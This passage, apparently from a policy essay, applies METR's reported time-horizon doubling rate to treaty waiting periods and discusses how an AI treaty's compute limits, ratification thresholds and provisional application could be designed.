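A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon used by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the report public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

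The table applies that rate to several waiting periods, as if no limit were slowing progress.

| Waiting period | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to a limit in the MIRI draft | 30 days | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Withdrawal notice proposed by Finke | 4 months | 1.1 | 2.2 times |
| Withdrawal notice in the MIRI draft | 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Antarctic Treaty, signature to entry into force | 18.7 months | 5.2 | 37 times |
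| Time between review conferences in the MIRI draft | 3 years | 10 | About 1,000 times |

If the trend continued for as long as the Antarctic Treaty took to enter into force, a time horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work. The trend may not continue, and a long time horizon does not necessarily mean danger. But diplomats who signed an AI treaty would have to expect that AI might be very different by the time the treaty took effect. The Antarctic Treaty's 30-year wait for a review conference would allow a hundred doublings, too many for the extrapolation to be meaningful.

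A fixed compute limit would also lose much of its force before the treaty took effect. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer 18.7 months after signature could use 10^24 calculations to build an AI system that would have needed about 5.6 × 10^24 when the treaty was signed. An automatic yearly reduction in the limit should therefore start from the date of signature.

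The drafters of an AI treaty would also want to avoid requiring too many ratifications before it takes effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states, and thirty years later it is still not in force. An AI treaty could take effect once the United States, China and the main chip-producing countries had ratified it, and let others join afterwards.

States can also apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade governed much of world trade on that basis from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it. States could apply an AI treaty's training limit and its duty to declare data centres from the day they sign, and leave the rest for ratification. But a government can usually end provisional application much more easily than it can withdraw from a treaty that is in force. In the United States,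 where ratification needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, a new president could drop the limits before the Senate had voted.
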